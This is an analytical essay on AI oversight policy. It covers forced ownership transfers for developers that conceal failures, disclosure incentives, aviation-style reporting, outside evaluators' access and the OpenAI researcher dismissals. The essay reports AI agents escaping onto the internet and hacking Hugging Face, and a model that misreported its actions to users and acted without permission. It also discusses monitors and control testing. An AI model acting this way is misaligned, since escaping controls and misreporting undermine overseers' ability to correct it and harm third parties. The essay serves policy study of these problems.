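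With these numbers, the threat works only if the chance of discovery is above 5%. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion because it was the victim. When agents move through a developer's own network, there may be no outsider to notice, and the chance of discovery depends mostly on the developer's staff.

The sale price also affects whether the threat of a transfer deters owners from hiding a failure. Blackstone paid James Packer's company in full for its stake in Crown, and an owner who expects similar treatment has little to fear. To be a deterrent, a transfer would have to make owners who hide a failure lose money as well as control.

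A developer that has already hidden something is in a worse position. It would lose 100 by confessing now, but still 20 by staying silent. A regulator could reduce the penalty for late confession, but the reduced penalty would have to be more than 5, or nobody would hurry to report, and less than 20, or nobody would accept it.

Forcing a transfer when a developer fails to correct problems brings back some of the incentive to hide them. Suppose a developer has reported one failure, promised repairs and then found another. If reporting the new failure carries a chance q of losing the company, the expected loss from reporting is 5 + 100q, which stays below the expected loss of 20 from hiding it only while q is less than 15%. Regulators could avoid this by judging the repairs on evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own reports, such as an inspector's tests.

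A developer can also avoid having to conceal a failure by never finding out about it. OpenAI had monitors but hadn't switched them on for the tests that led to the July attack. There is no public evidence that it left them off to avoid learning anything, but a transfer rule that applied only to known failures would reward a company that did. The rule would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

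The case for protecting disclosure is weakest when everybody can see the disaster. The developer can't hide it, so regulators could force a transfer without discouraging many warnings. They might still have trouble learning the causes, because the people who know them would have reasons to keep quiet.

### How aviation protects people who report

However, the decision to report a problem falls to an individual engineer or manager, who may lose their job over it even when the company loses very little. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by protecting individuals who report problems.

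On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

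NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, it was inadvertent, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a neutral body. It is harder to know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented, since flying has become safer for many reasons.

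The FAA also offers leniency to airlines that disclose and fix their own violations, which has failed at least once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept flying the aircraft for days before inspecting them. FAA inspectors later exposed this, and Southwest paid a $7.5 million penalty. Leniency for disclosure can therefore be too generous if the regulator doesn't check that the company has stopped the dangerous activity.

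A similar system for AI would suit the early warnings at OpenAI better than the attack. The staff who saw agents on the internet in May could have told a neutral body, which could have warned other developers without naming OpenAI. That might have helped, since Meta's Muse model also reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim, so under aviation's rules it would count as an accident and get no protection.

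### An investigator for AI incidents

Voluntary reports still leave out whatever people decide not to report. The federal investigator that Arnold and Llerena want could compel a developer to hand over that information. According to Common Dreams, they note that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after a crash, and that the NTSB can speak to employees and hire outside experts. Their AI agency would similarly work with outside groups such as METR.

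In the invented example, an investigator who raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50% would raise the expected penalty for hiding a failure from 20 to 50. Governments could then set tougher ordinary penalties for failures that are disclosed, up to 50, without making the expected penalty for silence lighter than the penalty for disclosure.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest limits to protect developers. Investigations would open only after a clear trigger and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company didn't face several inquiries at once. These limits seem reasonable, but they make the agency better at explaining a known incident than at finding a hidden one, because a developer that told nobody about a failure might never set off a trigger.

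Someone other than the investigator should decide who owns the company, because employees are likely to be more guarded if their answers could cost their managers the business. A court could make that decision, starting from the investigator's account of what happened and collecting its own evidence about who was at fault. This would take longer, and the managers would stay in place in the meantime unless the court suspended them.

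### Staff, theft, rivals and politics

A transfer could also drive away the people who know how to make the models safe. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. But experts leave under existing owners too. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. A regulator should therefore compare the staff a developer would lose in a transfer with those it is already losing.

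A handover could also make it easier to steal the model weights, because buyers, lawyers and technicians would need access to the company's systems while some of its employees were angry or leaving. Developers worry about theft even in calmer conditions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a model partly to protect its weights better. But many transfers don't require moving the weights. If a court replaces the directors or orders a sale of shares, the weights can stay on the same machines under the same security team. The risk is much greater when a new company has to copy the models onto its own hardware, so theft is mainly a reason to avoid that kind of transfer.

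Less careful rivals might gain an advantage while a developer was changing hands. Amodei (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposing a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But seeing owners lose their company for hiding a failure would also give rivals a reason to disclose their own. Correction under the existing owners can help rivals too, since a developer that pauses to repair its systems loses time. In late September Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggested that Anthropic avoid exploiting OpenAI's pause by holding back its most powerful new models until about the end of the year. He didn't want a formal commitment, because rivals that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

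The danger of political misuse is harder to reduce. An administration that disliked a developer's chief executive could use a real failure as an excuse to transfer the company to an ally. Requiring proof of concealment in court would help, because whether a company withheld a report is a narrower question than whether its culture is safe. Defenders of a transfer power can also point out that officials already pressure developers informally, without published criteria or a judge. That is a good argument for writing the power down, but a hostile official would still gain more from a formal power over ownership than from a temporary suspension.

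### Should the people who know the system stay in charge?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. It doesn't want the heads of AI laboratories to have any influence over policy. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that they are competent managers but argues that they shouldn't be able to veto efforts to stop their work. It adds that, in MIRI's experience, most of them aren't honest enough to make deals with. MIRI advises governments to consult independent researchers and people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign actors.

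In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) also objects to AI companies regulating themselves. He notes that Amodei called for a slower industry in September, when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Replacing a developer's leaders would not necessarily make it safe. MIRI argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone more eager to keep the money coming in. It also argues that other companies or countries would carry on developing AI if OpenAI closed. A new chief executive would face the same investors and competition, which is why MIRI wants a worldwide halt.

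The best reason to keep the existing people is that they are the most likely to know which saved versions of a model exist, which test results are misleading and which safeguards the engineers have switched off. Even OpenAI's staff were slow to find every copy of the research model behind the July attack, and outsiders would presumably have taken longer.

Amodei believes that a careful company at the front of the field makes others more careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Replacing a leader with this kind of influence could therefore make the whole industry less careful. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to stay ahead also pushes its rivals to race. The argument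 also doesn't apply to leaders who have hidden a failure, since they set a poor example for the industry.

MIRI's position and the practical one conflict less than they seem to, because a manager can explain the system to a successor, or help investigators find copies of a model, without any authority over whether training resumes. The conflict is sharper for the few senior researchers whose advice a new leader couldn't check. Their advice might work as a veto in practice, so a successor would need at least one other person who understood the models well enough to disagree.

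### Pauses and delays without a new owner

OpenAI has made several corrections under its existing leaders. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models.

Mowshowitz quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, and this time their warnings led to a decision.

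This is evidence that OpenAI can correct itself, but Altman's explanation weakens it. He told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety concerns favoured the same choice. A dangerous model that customers loved would be a harder test of OpenAI's ability to correct itself. OpenAI has also dropped only the product, and hopes to train future models from the same base.

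OpenAI has published guidelines for the safety case it wants to make before training a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The guidelines provide for dissenting views and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would also involve the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. His suggestion fits the missed warnings before the July attack.

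On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from its core model-building teams to alignment and other projects. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research later ones, to reduce the chance of AI improving itself without human control.

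*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to give up time than of how the company would behave after a scandal. The decision is more impressive because Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, and now has to answer to stock-market investors. But the company chose the length of the delay and can shorten it. Amodei himself wants the law to let the government block unsafe training and deployment.

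### How much can outside evaluators see?

Both companies have let outsiders in to check their work, on quite different terms. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

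METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the developer they evaluate, but it also reports early discussions with Hugging Face. Nvidia has ties to both Anthropic and Hugging Face, so an arrangement between them would need closer scrutiny.

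OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, the fourth, analyses the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is more like a contractor than an auditor.

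Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

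Apollo's right to publish is stronger than its access to staff. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. To publish something an employee told it, Apollo must either get OpenAI's formal confirmation or establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

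These terms improve on earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a three-week review of its monitoring system, which ended on 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, but the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what was redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. A regulator deciding whether correction had worked would need the full report and a second test.

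Even a fully informed evaluator may avoid the comparison between developers that a regulator most wants. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This probably helps keep several developers cooperating, but a court choosing between the present owners and a rival would need to know which of them ran its tests more safely.

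Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord does little to settle what those evaluators should see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy those commitments but still fall short of Altman's promise. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic can both comply with the accord while giving outsiders very different access. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its pledge would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

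### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and looked at their phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside researcher, and dismissed them about a week later.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

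Part of the dispute concerns Signal, a messaging app on which some of those dismissed had used disappearing messages. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for the dismissals. OpenAI replied that it hadn't approved the app but that using it wasn't the only reason. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was suspected of receiving the leak. METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. He denies being the source of any confidential information that reached reporters. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss one proposal with Greenblatt.

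Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had ignored her request to remove that access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an honest researcher can break a confidentiality rule. But the dismissals could discourage disclosure even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, and he says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. An independent review of the dismissals and clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help. Without them, OpenAI might be less likely to hear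 about the next failure.

### What would show that correction had failed?

A rising number of incidents would be poor evidence by itself that correction is failing, because a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them. An escape by a route that the developer said it had closed would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day after their tests restarted in July, so the first repair had clearly failed.

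Regulators could also measure how long a developer takes to find and stop a problem. If California's account is accurate, OpenAI noticed the September escape much sooner than the July one but was still slow to stop the training run. An evaluator could test this without waiting for an accident by staging a false alarm and recording who hears of it and who stops the run. The regulator should set the measures and deadlines before seeing the results, as with PG&E's stepwise oversight.

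Correction has probably also failed if the company restarts training before meeting its own published conditions, refuses to let anyone verify a repair, or keeps an evaluator away from the staff who know about the repair. One refusal might have an innocent explanation, such as a trade secret, but repeated refusals on the same subject would be harder to excuse.

A successful repair may also stop working. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A regulator that approved a monitoring system for one model would therefore have to test it again on the next.

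By these measures, OpenAI's correction looked unfinished in early December 2026, but it had not clearly failed. The company had shelved a model and let in more evaluators, but outsiders had not yet verified some of its repairs. California alleges that OpenAI reported far fewer losses of control to the public than to investigators, and the most important open question is why. Different definitions or a slow count could explain the gap. But if a court finds that OpenAI's leaders knew the public figure was too low, the problem would be concealment, which a better monitoring system would not fix.
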